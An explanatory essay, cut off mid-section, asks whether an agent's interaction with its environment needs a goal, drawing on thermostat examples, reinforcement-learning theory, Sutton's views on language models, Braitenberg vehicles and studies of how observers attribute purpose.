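# Does an agent's interaction with its environment require a goal?

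## What is an interaction, and where could a goal enter it?

An agent, in the broad sense common to robotics, biology and artificial intelligence, is something that acts on its surroundings and responds to the results. Examples include a bee foraging in a flowerbed, a robot vacuum cleaner and, on many accounts, a thermostat. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent senses the result. Researchers call this repeated cycle the sensorimotor loop. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) traces the idea to the "function-circle" that the biologist Jakob von Uexküll published in 1934.

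Many definitions of agency and intelligence include a goal as well as the loop. A goal is a state or course of events toward which the agent is directed, or toward which somebody describes it as directed. Whether interaction needs a goal is hard to settle, partly because "goal" and "need" each have several meanings. A machine small enough that we can examine every part helps to distinguish them.

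### Two machines in a loop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a very lean formal version of the loop. Time runs in steps. The agent and the environment share a set $A$ of possible actions and a set $S$ of possible sensor values. The agent has a set $X$ of internal states and two functions. Its readout function $r: X \to A$ gives the action that goes with each internal state, and its update function $u: X \times S \to X$ gives the next internal state from the present one and the latest sensor value. The environment has its own states, $Y$, and a single evolution function $e: Y \times A \to Y \times S$, which takes the present state and the agent's action and returns a new state together with a sensor value. Coupled, the two make one system whose every step is

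$$h(x, y) = (u(x, s),\, y'), \quad \text{where } (y', s) = e(y, r(x)).$$

The agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the reading changes the agent. The two machines differ in form only for convenience. As Virgo and colleagues point out, either could have taken the other's form, and nothing in the mathematics makes one of them the agent.

Now take a room whose temperature is a whole number of degrees from 18 to 22. A heater that is on raises the temperature by one degree per step, and a heater that is off lets it fall by one, within those limits. After each step the thermostat senses the new temperature. It switches the heater off at 21 or more, switches it on at 19 or less, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The thermostat's internal state is just "on" or "off", its readout function passes that state to the heater, and its update function is the switching rule. Start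 it in a cold room with the heater on:

| Step | Heater | Room before | Room after, as sensed | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 18 | 19 | on |
| 2 | on | 19 | 20 | on |
| 3 | on | 20 | 21 | off |
| 4 | off | 21 | 20 | off |
| 5 | off | 20 | 19 | on |
| 6 | on | 19 | 20 | on |

Step 6 repeats step 2, so the room repeats a four-step cycle forever. The thermostat and room together have ten possible states. Four are in the cycle, and each of the other six leads into it within two steps. The system's only memory shows at 20 degrees, where the temperature rises next if the heater is on and falls if it is off.

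The three functions and the present state are enough to calculate every later state of this interaction, and the calculation never uses "too cold" or "as it should be". The thresholds are 19 and 21 probably because somebody wanted the room near 20, but that is a fact about where the device came from. A switch with the same thresholds, assembled by accident, would produce an identical table.

The point also holds for larger examples. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (2015) takes a similar approach to simulated barrel-shaped robots and finds a wide variety of rolling motions. All of them are attractors, patterns that a system settles into and returns to after a disturbance. The thermostat's cycle is an attractor too. The equations describe only this return, but it looks much like trying, which may be why observers so readily see purpose in such systems. The point still holds when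 chance is added. The 2016 paper on the Umwelt replaces each function with a probability distribution, and these distributions, together with a starting distribution, determine the probabilities of the entire process.

### Four places for a success criterion

A success criterion is any standard by which an outcome counts as better or worse, whether or not the agent represents that standard. It can come from an observer, a designer, a learning rule or the agent's own make-up.

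An observer supplies a goal by naming a good set, the states of the agent and environment that the observer considers acceptable. Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat with a good set of 19 to 25 °C, and they describe the set as "imposed on the system by the observer". Suppose one observer of the little room picks 19 to 21 °C. Once the thermostat is in its cycle, it never fails. If a second observer picks 20 to 22 °C, the same thermostat fails at one step in four. The observers agree on every entry in the table but disagree about whether the thermostat succeeds.

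A designer may write down the same set as a specification, which has consequences because the designer can rebuild a device that falls short. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical feedback, puts the designer's standard into the loop. In the usual exchange, the agent picks an action at each step and the environment returns a new state and a reward. *Position* (2026) restates this exchange while arguing that deployed systems should never stop learning. The reward is a number that training pushes the agent to accumulate. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, given what has happened so far. The thermostat also has a policy, though nobody trained it. The most recent reading other than 20 determines what it does.

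*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes a reward because its test is meant to suit any machine, and a task can't be explained in words to a dog or to most programs. The reward is a signal with the simplest possible meaning, which is how good the agent's situation is. In the paper's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which comes up half the time, while none and two each come up a quarter of the time. If the payout is removed and the guesses are treated as button presses, the player can still watch the coins and learn that one head comes up half the time, and the only change is that no button is the right one to press.

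Formal work often defines interaction first and adds the goal separately. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define agent and environment using only actions and observations. They introduce reward and performance afterwards, to state the problem facing an "agent designer". *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the goal as a further assumption, a preference ordering over histories, where a history is the record of everything the agent and environment have exchanged. A goal need not be expressible as a reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward function can capture a preference only if the preference obeys five axioms, one of which forbids leaving any two outcomes unranked. A tenant who wants both warmth and silence, but won't say how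 much of one is worth how much of the other, has goals that violate this axiom.

The third entry point is the loss used by a learning rule. A loss is a number that measures how badly a system is doing, and the rule adjusts the system's settings to reduce it. If the thermostat's switch-off point is adjustable and starts at 22, the room runs from 19 up to 22 and back in six steps, and the loss, measured as the average squared distance from 20 degrees, is 7/6. With the switch-off point at 21, the loss is 1/2. A routine that tries both settings and keeps the one with the lower loss has learned something, by the standard of that loss. One can then delete both the routine and the loss, and the thermostat will run exactly as in the table, so a standard can shape an agent without being present in anything the agent later does.

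In all these cases the standard comes from outside the thermostat. Some biologists and philosophers think that living things have standards of their own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts the goal that a designer assigns to a machine with the standard that a system acquires because some courses of events preserve it and others end in its breakdown. The thermostat has no standard of the second kind, because it lasts as well at 18 degrees as at 20.

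### Required for what?

The trace shows that no criterion is required for the exchange to occur. But "required" has at least four other senses, and the answer may be different for those.

One place a goal could enter is the definition of an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a widely used definition under which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and use them to steer its experience. An agent's interaction then requires a goal by definition, but the condition is easy to meet. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat, stuck on one setting, can pass as a device whose goal is that setting, and that a reward of zero at every step is consistent with any behaviour. The condition therefore excludes systems only once someone specifies which goals count as serious.

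*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rival test that doesn't mention goals. Under this test, a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if what it observes can influence it (plasticity) and it can influence what it will observe (empowerment). Taken informally, the thermostat passes, because a reading of 21 changes what it does, and what it does changes the next reading. But the room passes too, because agent and environment trade places when the labels "action" and "observation" are swapped, and the plasticity of each is the empowerment of the other. A reader who finds it absurd to call the room an agent has a reason to want another condition, and a goal is the obvious candidate, though not the only one.

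Judging an interaction requires a criterion, but the criterion can be anybody's. The observer who wants 20 to 22 degrees can rate the thermostat poorly without assuming that it had that goal.

It is harder to say whether an agent can learn from an interaction without a criterion, because the answer depends on what learning is. If learning means that experience changes the policy, we have to decide what counts as a change before we can ask whether learning needs a goal. "A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" treats a learning rule as a function from histories to simpler policies, with no reward among its inputs, and proves that any agent can be described as switching among simpler policies in infinitely many ways. A thermostat, for example, learns forever if the simple policies are "always on" and "always off", because it keeps switching between them, but it never learns if its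 whole rule counts as one policy. "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" argues that the field tends to treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which learning can stop. Learning in that sense needs a task by definition. The essay prefers to treat learning as adaptation, which leaves open whether it needs a criterion.

The last sense is whether acting and sensing can yield understanding. A useful concept here is a world model, which is internal information that lets an agent predict the effects of its actions. The thermostat has none. If its wiring were reversed, so that "on" cooled the room and "off" warmed it, the same rules would drive the temperature to 18 or 22 and hold it there indefinitely. No part of the device would detect the change, because no part had made a prediction. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without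 an objective, but they set the case aside because they think such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This gives someone testing an agent a reason to want a goal, but it doesn't settle whether the agent itself needs one. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to definitions that assume ready-made goals. They argue that general intelligence begins with forming problems, and that goals may themselves form during interaction.

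### Three grades of objective-free learning

Writers who say that learning does not need an objective do not always mean the same thing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses "objective-free" to describe open-ended search for novelty, rather than search that ends at a target. But searching for novelty still requires distinguishing the new from the familiar and favoring the new. Three grades are worth separating.

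In the mildest case, the agent learns without a task set from outside, but it may still receive a reward computed from its own experience. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) distinguishes an external reward function, which may use facts that the agent's sensors cannot reach, from an internal one. A learning thermostat rewarded for readings it had rarely recorded would occasionally bring the room to 18 or 22 degrees, even though no tenant had asked for either temperature.

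A stricter grade allows no reward. The agent has no number to accumulate from step to step, though its learning rule may still increase or decrease some quantity. Examples include fitting a world model by reducing its prediction errors, and the rule in *Higher coordination with less control* (2009), which adjusts chains of simulated robots to maximise information in the sensorimotor loop.

In the strictest grade the learning optimises no quantity at all. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, offer the best worked case. Their simulated humanoid has 18 motors, and a single layer of artificial neurons turns joint readings into motor commands. The connection $C_{ij}$ from sensor $j$ to motor $i$ changes according to

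$$\tau \dot{C}_{ij} = \tilde{\dot{y}}_i \dot{x}_j - C_{ij}.$$

Here $\dot{x}_j$ is how fast the sensor reading is changing, and $\tilde{\dot{y}}_i$ is how fast the motor command is changing, as reconstructed from its later effects on the sensors. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the connections change, and the final term makes old connections fade. Connections therefore grow between sensor readings and motor commands that change together. Every run started with all connections at zero, and nothing in the rule refers to crawling or wheels. When the robot was dropped on the floor, it went through a long series of movements and ended up crawling forwards. When it was seated with its hands on the cranks of a heavy wheel, it ended up turning the wheel steadily.

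The designers still had some influence on the behavior. They chose the overall strength of the feedback, and reconstructing the commands requires an inverse model, which maps sensed effects back to the commands that caused them. For a six-legged robot, Der and Martius structured this mapping by hand so that particular legs would move in opposite phase, which amounts to asking for a gait. The humanoid's mapping only pairs each joint sensor with its own motor, so its crawling is cleaner evidence.

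There is a more general difficulty with "no quantity optimised". Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that if a learning rule improves some numerical measure of performance over a period of time, then under mild conditions one can rewrite it as

$$\dot{\theta} = -M^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable settings, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss and $M$ is a matrix that redefines distance among the settings. In other words the rule is going straight downhill on $\mathcal{L}$, given a suitable notion of "straight". An observer who finds any number that falls while the robot learns can therefore redescribe the robot as minimising it. The strictest grade has to be a claim about what the rule computes and what its makers put in, because it cannot be a claim about which descriptions are available.

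The redescription has a limit. If the settings return to earlier values, any loss that depends only on the settings also returns to its earlier value, so it cannot have fallen throughout the learning. Der and Martius report that their robots wander among temporary patterns of movement. To the extent that the connections return to earlier values, no fixed loss of that kind accounts for the whole course of the learning.

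## Why do some hold that without a goal there is only behaviour?

Der and Martius's humanoid crawled without being told to. By the standard of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, such a machine would still only be behaving. Sutton explained this standard in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, when Patel asked him about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of human writing.

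Sutton made his case across several answers. In order, it goes like this:

1. An agent that keeps learning must learn during its ordinary interaction with the world, so something in that interaction has to show it what is right.
2. Only a goal makes one action right and another wrong, or one better than another.
3. A language model in conversation has no goal, so no reply it receives can show that it said the wrong thing.
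4. It therefore cannot learn from the conversation. What it absorbed in training cannot count as prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and here there is no truth to guess at.
5. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system with no goals is "just a behaving system".

Sutton has long demanded that a machine be able to tell right from wrong by itself. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he complained that researchers had kept responsibility for their systems' decisions and knowledge. Days later he turned the complaint into the principle that a system can build up and keep only as much knowledge as it can check. In one of his examples, a robot labels something a doorway and then can't get through. Unless the robot can detect the failure, it will keep making the same mistake until a person steps in.

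### Two definitions of intelligence

The last step relies on a definition from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who in 1998 called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational" excludes physical abilities such as strength and reach, so two climbers who work out the same route up a mountain may be equally intelligent even if only one is strong enough to climb it. "No goals, no intelligence" follows directly from this definition, without the material about feedback and learning, but someone who doubts the conclusion can also doubt the definition.

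Legg and Hutter reached nearly the same view by collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence and extracting what they had in common. They say intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They allow that intelligence could exist in the abstract without a goal, but they include one because, they argue, such intelligence would be unobservable and useless. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, so they use a reward, which can represent winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

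Discussing a 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge, they also suggest that information is mere "data" unless it can serve a number of purposes. This is close to Sutton's denial that a goalless system has prior knowledge, but it doesn't fully support him. Information can be useful for many purposes before anyone has a goal, just as a map can be useful for many journeys before anyone has planned one.

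Their coin game shows that a goal-based measure can miss what an agent has learned. One player has worked out the exact bias of the coins but guesses at random because it doesn't care about the payout. It wins one round in three, whatever the bias. A second player has learned nothing and always guesses one head, which wins half the rounds if the coins are fair. In that environment, Legg and Hutter's measure ranks the second player higher. That ranking is reasonable if intelligence means achievement, but it is a poor guide to which player understands the coins.

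### From goals to rewards

In an interview published by AIhub, Sutton said that one has to have a goal, and that reward is a modern way to formulate it. This view draws on his reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be treated as the aim of making one number, added up over time, as large as possible on average. If both the hypothesis and McCarthy's definition are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

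In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference over histories and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to several histories. An agent's policy and its environment together produce a lottery, so a ranking of lotteries also ranks policies. The preference does not include the environment, which only limits what can happen. They prove that a reward can express the preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

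| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The preference ranks any two lotteries, though it may call them equal | A judge cannot rank justice against mercy and does not think them equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A diner prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone | A courier wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average fuel use under a cap |
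| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A passenger would like to arrive sooner but will accept no added risk of a crash, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | A diner never wants the same dinner two nights running |

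The courier's case is less obvious than the others. Suppose the courier may burn an average of at most 10 litres of fuel a day. Route A earns 5 and burns 10 litres, while route B earns 8 but burns 14, so the courier prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day between the chosen route and a short errand that earns nothing and burns 4 litres. Average fuel use is then 7 litres with A and 9 with B, both within the cap. The courier now prefers B, which earns an average of 4 a day against 2.5 for A, even though the errand is the same in both mixtures. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a constraint on an average can fall outside the hypothesis.

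They add the fifth condition to four standard ones from the theory of rational choice. When the factor is 1, the condition requires a simple kind of indifference. Suppose a fair coin will decide between a concert and a lecture, and one of the two must have an hour's queue before it. The agent must not care which one gets the queue, even if it much prefers the concert.

If all five conditions hold, there is a utility $u$ that is higher for preferred histories, with the utility of a lottery being the average over its histories. It has the form

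$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is one step (an observation and an action), $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with that step placed in front, and an empty history has utility 0. Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount, the factor by which the step scales everything after it. A history of three steps is therefore worth $r_1 + \gamma_1 r_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 r_3$.

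The first four conditions alone yield a kind of reward, namely the amount each step adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the whole history. The fifth condition makes the latest step sufficient. The diner who wants variety shows why this condition matters. Pasta has to be worth more than rice after a night of rice and less after a night of pasta, so no fixed reward for pasta works in both cases. If each observation includes the previous night's dinner, the latest step is enough, because the reward can be 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat.

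The proof starts from a preference, so it does not show that every agent has preferences of the required kind. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people often choose in ways that break the standard conditions, as psychologists have found. They reply that a person's goal differs from the behaviour that comes from pursuing it, and that their result presumes goals that can be stated rationally. This reply keeps the theorem intact, but it also means that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has such a preference.

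The preference need not be the agent's own. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to a designer who observes histories, ranks them and sends the agent a reward. Anyone could rank the thermostat's histories in the same way. One could also call the thermostat indifferent to everything, which satisfies all five conditions with a reward of zero throughout. If it has no ranking at all, not even a universal tie, it fails completeness and the theorem does not apply. So the theorem can't settle whether a system without a goal is possible. A year later, David Abel, who helped write the proof, and two colleagues listed the reward hypothesis among what they called the field's dogmas.

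### Being true and being successful

A more basic problem with Sutton's argument is that his own account includes learning that does not come from reward. He tells Patel that in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward. He then offers what he calls an even simpler case, an agent making a model of the world. The agent predicts what will happen and sees what happens, so there is ground truth. Later he divides an agent into a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the agent's present situation, and a model of what its actions lead to. He says the model is "not learned from reward" but from doing things and seeing the result, and that reward is a small though crucial part of what it covers.

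An agent that only makes predictions is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a goal gives an agent something to be right about. Suppose a robot pushes blocks across a table and predicts how far each will slide. One block has lead inside and stops sooner than predicted. The robot was wrong, and it can detect the error and revise its estimate, yet no push was better than another. A failed prediction gives the agent a reason to change the prediction, whereas an unmet goal gives it a reason to change the outcome. In the passage on language models, Sutton moves directly from there being no right thing to say to there being no truth, as if these were the same standard.

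Moments later, Sutton makes a better complaint, which is that a chatbot has no real expectation of what the person will say next, because an unexpected reply doesn't change it. Patel objects that a model will give a prediction if asked, and that models working on a mathematics problem sometimes notice a mistake and start again. Sutton answers that responding to a question about the future is not the same as being surprised by it. Who is right depends partly on what counts as a new policy. If a new approach in the middle of a problem counts, the model has learned something. Whether the thermostat learns depends on the same kind of choice. In either case, the complaint is about whether predictions are true, and a system with no goal could meet that standard.

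A defender of Sutton might say that truth often comes down to whether an action succeeds. In his 2001 essays, for example, a machine that has to check its own knowledge counts something as a chair because trying to sit on it works, not because it sets off a chair detector. But in a March 2000 essay, Sutton had already proposed that much of what we know consists of predictions about what we would find if we followed a certain way of acting until a certain event. The prediction "If I run my sitting routine here, I will end up supported" is true or false whether or not the agent wants to sit. Goals may well explain why the agent has a sitting routine, and so why it sorts the world into things to sit on and everything else, but it can check that sorting just by running the routine and observing the result.

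A stronger defence starts from how little any agent can learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton argues that the world is massively more complex than any mind, so an agent's picture of it will always be a severe approximation. He concludes that learning must never stop. One could also conclude that an agent has to decide which errors to tolerate, and that a goal would help it decide. A squirrel, for example, can be wrong about tides but needs to be right about branches. This is a good reason to want a goal, though a bias towards whatever is nearby might partly serve the same purpose. But the argument only concerns which truths an agent learns, so it doesn't support the claim that there are no truths without a goal.

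### Is next-token prediction a goal?

Patel answered the charge that language models have no goal by saying that their goal is next-token prediction. Sutton disagreed because a model has no influence over the tokens it predicts, so its predictions don't change the world. Patel conceded that next-token prediction wasn't a goal about the external world, but Sutton maintained that a system that only makes predictions has no goal of any kind, even if its predictions are accurate.

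Yet shortly before this he had described the next token as what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than a forecast of the world's response. The two remarks sound inconsistent, but one fits training and the other fits conversation. During training on a fixed text, the model is corrected against the true token, and its guess has no effect on what comes next. In conversation, the model's tokens do affect what comes next, but the replies don't change its weights. A squirrel, by contrast, acts on its world and learns from the result at the same time.

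*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues more fully for drawing the line at influence. It compares two programs. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. After each training image it receives the correct label, and its answer doesn't affect which image it sees next. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It never receives the correct move. It receives only the next screen and any change in the score, and its moves affect which screens it sees.

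The learning rule makes use of that effect. DQN keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing but leads to a coin worth 10, while a pebble outside is worth 1, and taking either object ends the game. All estimates start at 0 and the discount is 0.9. After some practice the estimate for taking the coin reaches 10. The next time the program opens the door, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the estimate for opening the door climbs towards 9 and overtakes the pebble. The program now opens the door because of what opening it leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour,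 and for him it is what separates agents, which have goals, from systems that merely have functions.

Butlin's account supports Sutton on next-token prediction, at least while the training text is fixed. A chatbot's words do feed into its later inputs, but Butlin adds that such influence is not enough if the learning method takes no account of it. His account also counts against the claim that only a goal supplies a norm, a standard by which something can do well or badly, because he thinks a function can supply one too. A heart can pump badly and AlexNet can mistake a panda for something else, though Butlin counts neither as an agent with a goal.

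Any goal in next-token training belongs to the training routine rather than to the finished model. In a 2001 essay, Sutton argued that the essence of purpose is varying one's means to reach a fixed end. In an example he took from William James, an air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog keeps trying until it finds a way round. Next-token training fits Sutton's description, since the training routine repeatedly adjusts the model's settings to reduce its errors. But the routine does the varying, just as a separate routine chose the thermostat's switch-off point, and the finished model can run without the training routine.

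Sutton's 2025 remarks apply best to models trained only to predict the next token. Developers now also train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Patel raised this in the interview, citing a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof", but objected that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. By Butlin's test, too, a model that learns to write an early line because of what it makes possible later would seem to have a goal. So the claim that language models have no goals doesn't hold for models trained this way.

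In 2026 he still described having a goal as a central part of intelligence, alongside learning. But his main criticism of language models was now that their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change in use. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, he called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough that amounts to 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, accepted two exceptions to the claim about weights, both models from the coding-tool company Cursor that receive updates based on data from many users. Frozen weights don't imply the absence of a goal, since a chess program whose settings never change still plays to win.

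### Where the goal comes from, and who says it is there

Weinbaum and Veitas's objection to ready-made goals applies to Sutton as well as to McCarthy and to Legg and Hutter, because a definition that starts from goals hides how they form. Sutton's own description of babies gives the objection some support. He says they wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy and no targets for those movements. He means this as evidence against learning by imitation, but it also describes a great deal of interaction before any obvious goal.

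He would presumably reply that the infant has a reward from the start. When Patel asked him what the reward should be for a general learning agent, he said that the reward function is arbitrary. It might be winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He added that there should also be a component for increasing understanding of one's environment. If understanding the world is itself a reward, the robot with its blocks can have a goal, which answers the objection. But so can nearly anything else that learns, so the claim that learning needs a goal is true but rules out very little. If understanding does not count unless the agent receives a signal for it, the robot remains a counterexample.

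Sutton's earlier writing makes the difficulty worse. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he posted a note called "The Definition of Intelligence" on his website on July 9, 2016. The note starts from McCarthy's definition and asks how one can tell whether a system really has a goal. Sutton answers that having a goal is a property of the relationship between the system and an observer, and not really of the system itself, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal for an observer who can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant for the homeowner, but not for the engineer who repairs it. A chess computer has the goal of checkmate for a weak opponent, but perhaps not for its programmer, who may predict it better, and beat it, by thinking about how it works. Sutton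 made the same point in a 2020 paper, according to mkschleg's summary in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

On this account, whether a language model has a goal depends on who is observing it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will usually predict its behaviour better by assuming it is trying to provide one than by thinking about its weights, so for that person it has a goal and some degree of intelligence. Sutton accepted this consequence for the thermostat in 2016, when he listed it among the things that achieve goals to some degree.

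One can hold both views only if "goal" means two things. In the definition of intelligence, a goal is part of a useful description. In the argument about learning, it has to be something that affects the agent during the interaction, as a reward does. The thermostat has a goal in the first sense, and a homeowner's description of it may be the best one available, but the thermostat receives no such signal to learn from. A system can therefore lack what Sutton thinks learning requires and still have a goal by his own definition, so "it merely behaves" does not follow from "nothing in the interaction tells it what is right".

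## How do observers decide that an embodied system has a goal?

A homeowner who says the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm has chosen one description over others. People make such choices quickly and on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard cutouts of two triangles and a disc, one position at a time, on a lit sheet of glass. In the film, the shapes moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door.

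Heider and Simmel showed 114 people a film of moving cardboard shapes, according to The Psychologist, and asked 34 of them simply to write down what happened. Only one of the 34 described the film in strictly geometrical terms, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. Nearly everyone saw the two triangles fight. When a flap and a shape moved together, viewers almost always took the shape to be moving the flap. A film of cardboard can't show which one pushes the other, so the viewers inferred the cause themselves.

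Other viewers answered questions about the characters. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer* reports that 97% described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the disc as frightened, timid or the like. These percentages are weaker evidence than the free descriptions, because Heider and Simmel's first question, "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", presupposes that the triangle is a person.

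The effect doesn't depend on a fight. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, describes newer films, 13 to 23 seconds long, that use simple shapes to tell other stories. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* (2024) compared an ordinary screen with a virtual-reality headset, and its results suggest that people form stronger emotional connections with the shapes when wearing the headset.

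One explanation for why observers over-attribute goals, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise from the psychologist Justin Barrett in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. If that is right, a strong impression of purpose is poor evidence of purpose, though not worthless. Heider and Simmel had arranged every movement in their film, so a viewer who saw a chase had probably detected a real plan, but it was the filmmakers' plan and not the triangle's.

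### Wiring that looks like wanting

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg examined the same habit by designing imaginary carts, each with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of two rear wheels. Each sensor connects directly to the motor on its own side or the opposite side, and light either speeds that motor up or slows it down, which gives four designs.

| Wiring | What the vehicle does near a lamp | Braitenberg's description |
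|---|---|---|
| Each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side | Turns away, going fastest when close | Fear |
| Each sensor speeds up the opposite wheel | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggression |
| Each sensor slows the wheel on its own side | Turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it | Love |
| Each sensor slows the opposite wheel | Lingers nearby, then turns away and drives off | Exploring |

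When a lamp is ahead of the first vehicle and to its left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. This fully explains why the vehicle flees, without any reference to fear. Braitenberg thought that someone who saw only the behaviour would tend to guess a much more complicated mechanism, because inventing a mechanism that behaves in a certain way is easier than working out the mechanism from the behaviour.

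Still, "fear" and the wiring diagram lead to different predictions. If someone covers the left sensor without moving the lamp, only the right wheel speeds up, so the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Someone who knew only that the vehicle "fears" lamps wouldn't expect that. Observers can test a description in terms of goals by changing something and seeing whether the description still works, which they can't do with an impression from a single film.

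### Feedback and attractors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), long before Braitenberg's book, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a criterion that an observer could apply without guessing at minds. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They argued that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals about how far the system is from the goal correct its course. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but an ordinary clock doesn't, even though somebody made it for a purpose.

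The thermostat passes. So does Braitenberg's "loving" vehicle, since any difference between its two sensors turns it in the direction that shrinks the difference.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition covers far too much, since nearly everything that stops somewhere ends up in a definite relation to something, including a boulder at the foot of a hill. He also objected that the definition fails for goals that don't exist. People have gone looking for the Holy Grail, and a man can search a dark room for matches when there are none. The man plainly has a purpose, but no signal from the matches can be correcting his course.

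Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year that purpose is a matter of degree, that it depends partly on the observer's interests, and that science has to study people and machines by the same methods. This answers the first complaint fairly well, especially if purpose requires feedback, which rules out the boulder, but it doesn't deal with the missing matches. The obvious fix is to put the goal inside the searcher, as something like a stored description of matches that ends the search when it fits. But then an observer can't identify the goal just by watching how the system moves relative to its target.

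In 2023 the systems theorist Francis Heylighen dropped the target altogether and argued that a goal is an attractor, the kind of stable pattern that the thermostat settles into. As *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account, the basin of an attractor is the set of all states that lead back to it, and a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances leave it inside the basin. The usual signs of purpose follow, such as reaching the same end from different starting points and persisting despite obstacles. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom, so Heylighen restricts the account to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy to keep going.

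Cool and colleagues tried these ideas on artificial creatures in Lenia, a simulated grid of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's number based on a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Some patterns hold together under this rule and glide across the grid. The experimenters chose four of these patterns and made parts of the grid unreadable, so that cells there dropped out of the averages and the remaining neighbours counted for more. They ran each creature for 2,000 steps in ten such environments, starting from the centre in each of 360 directions.

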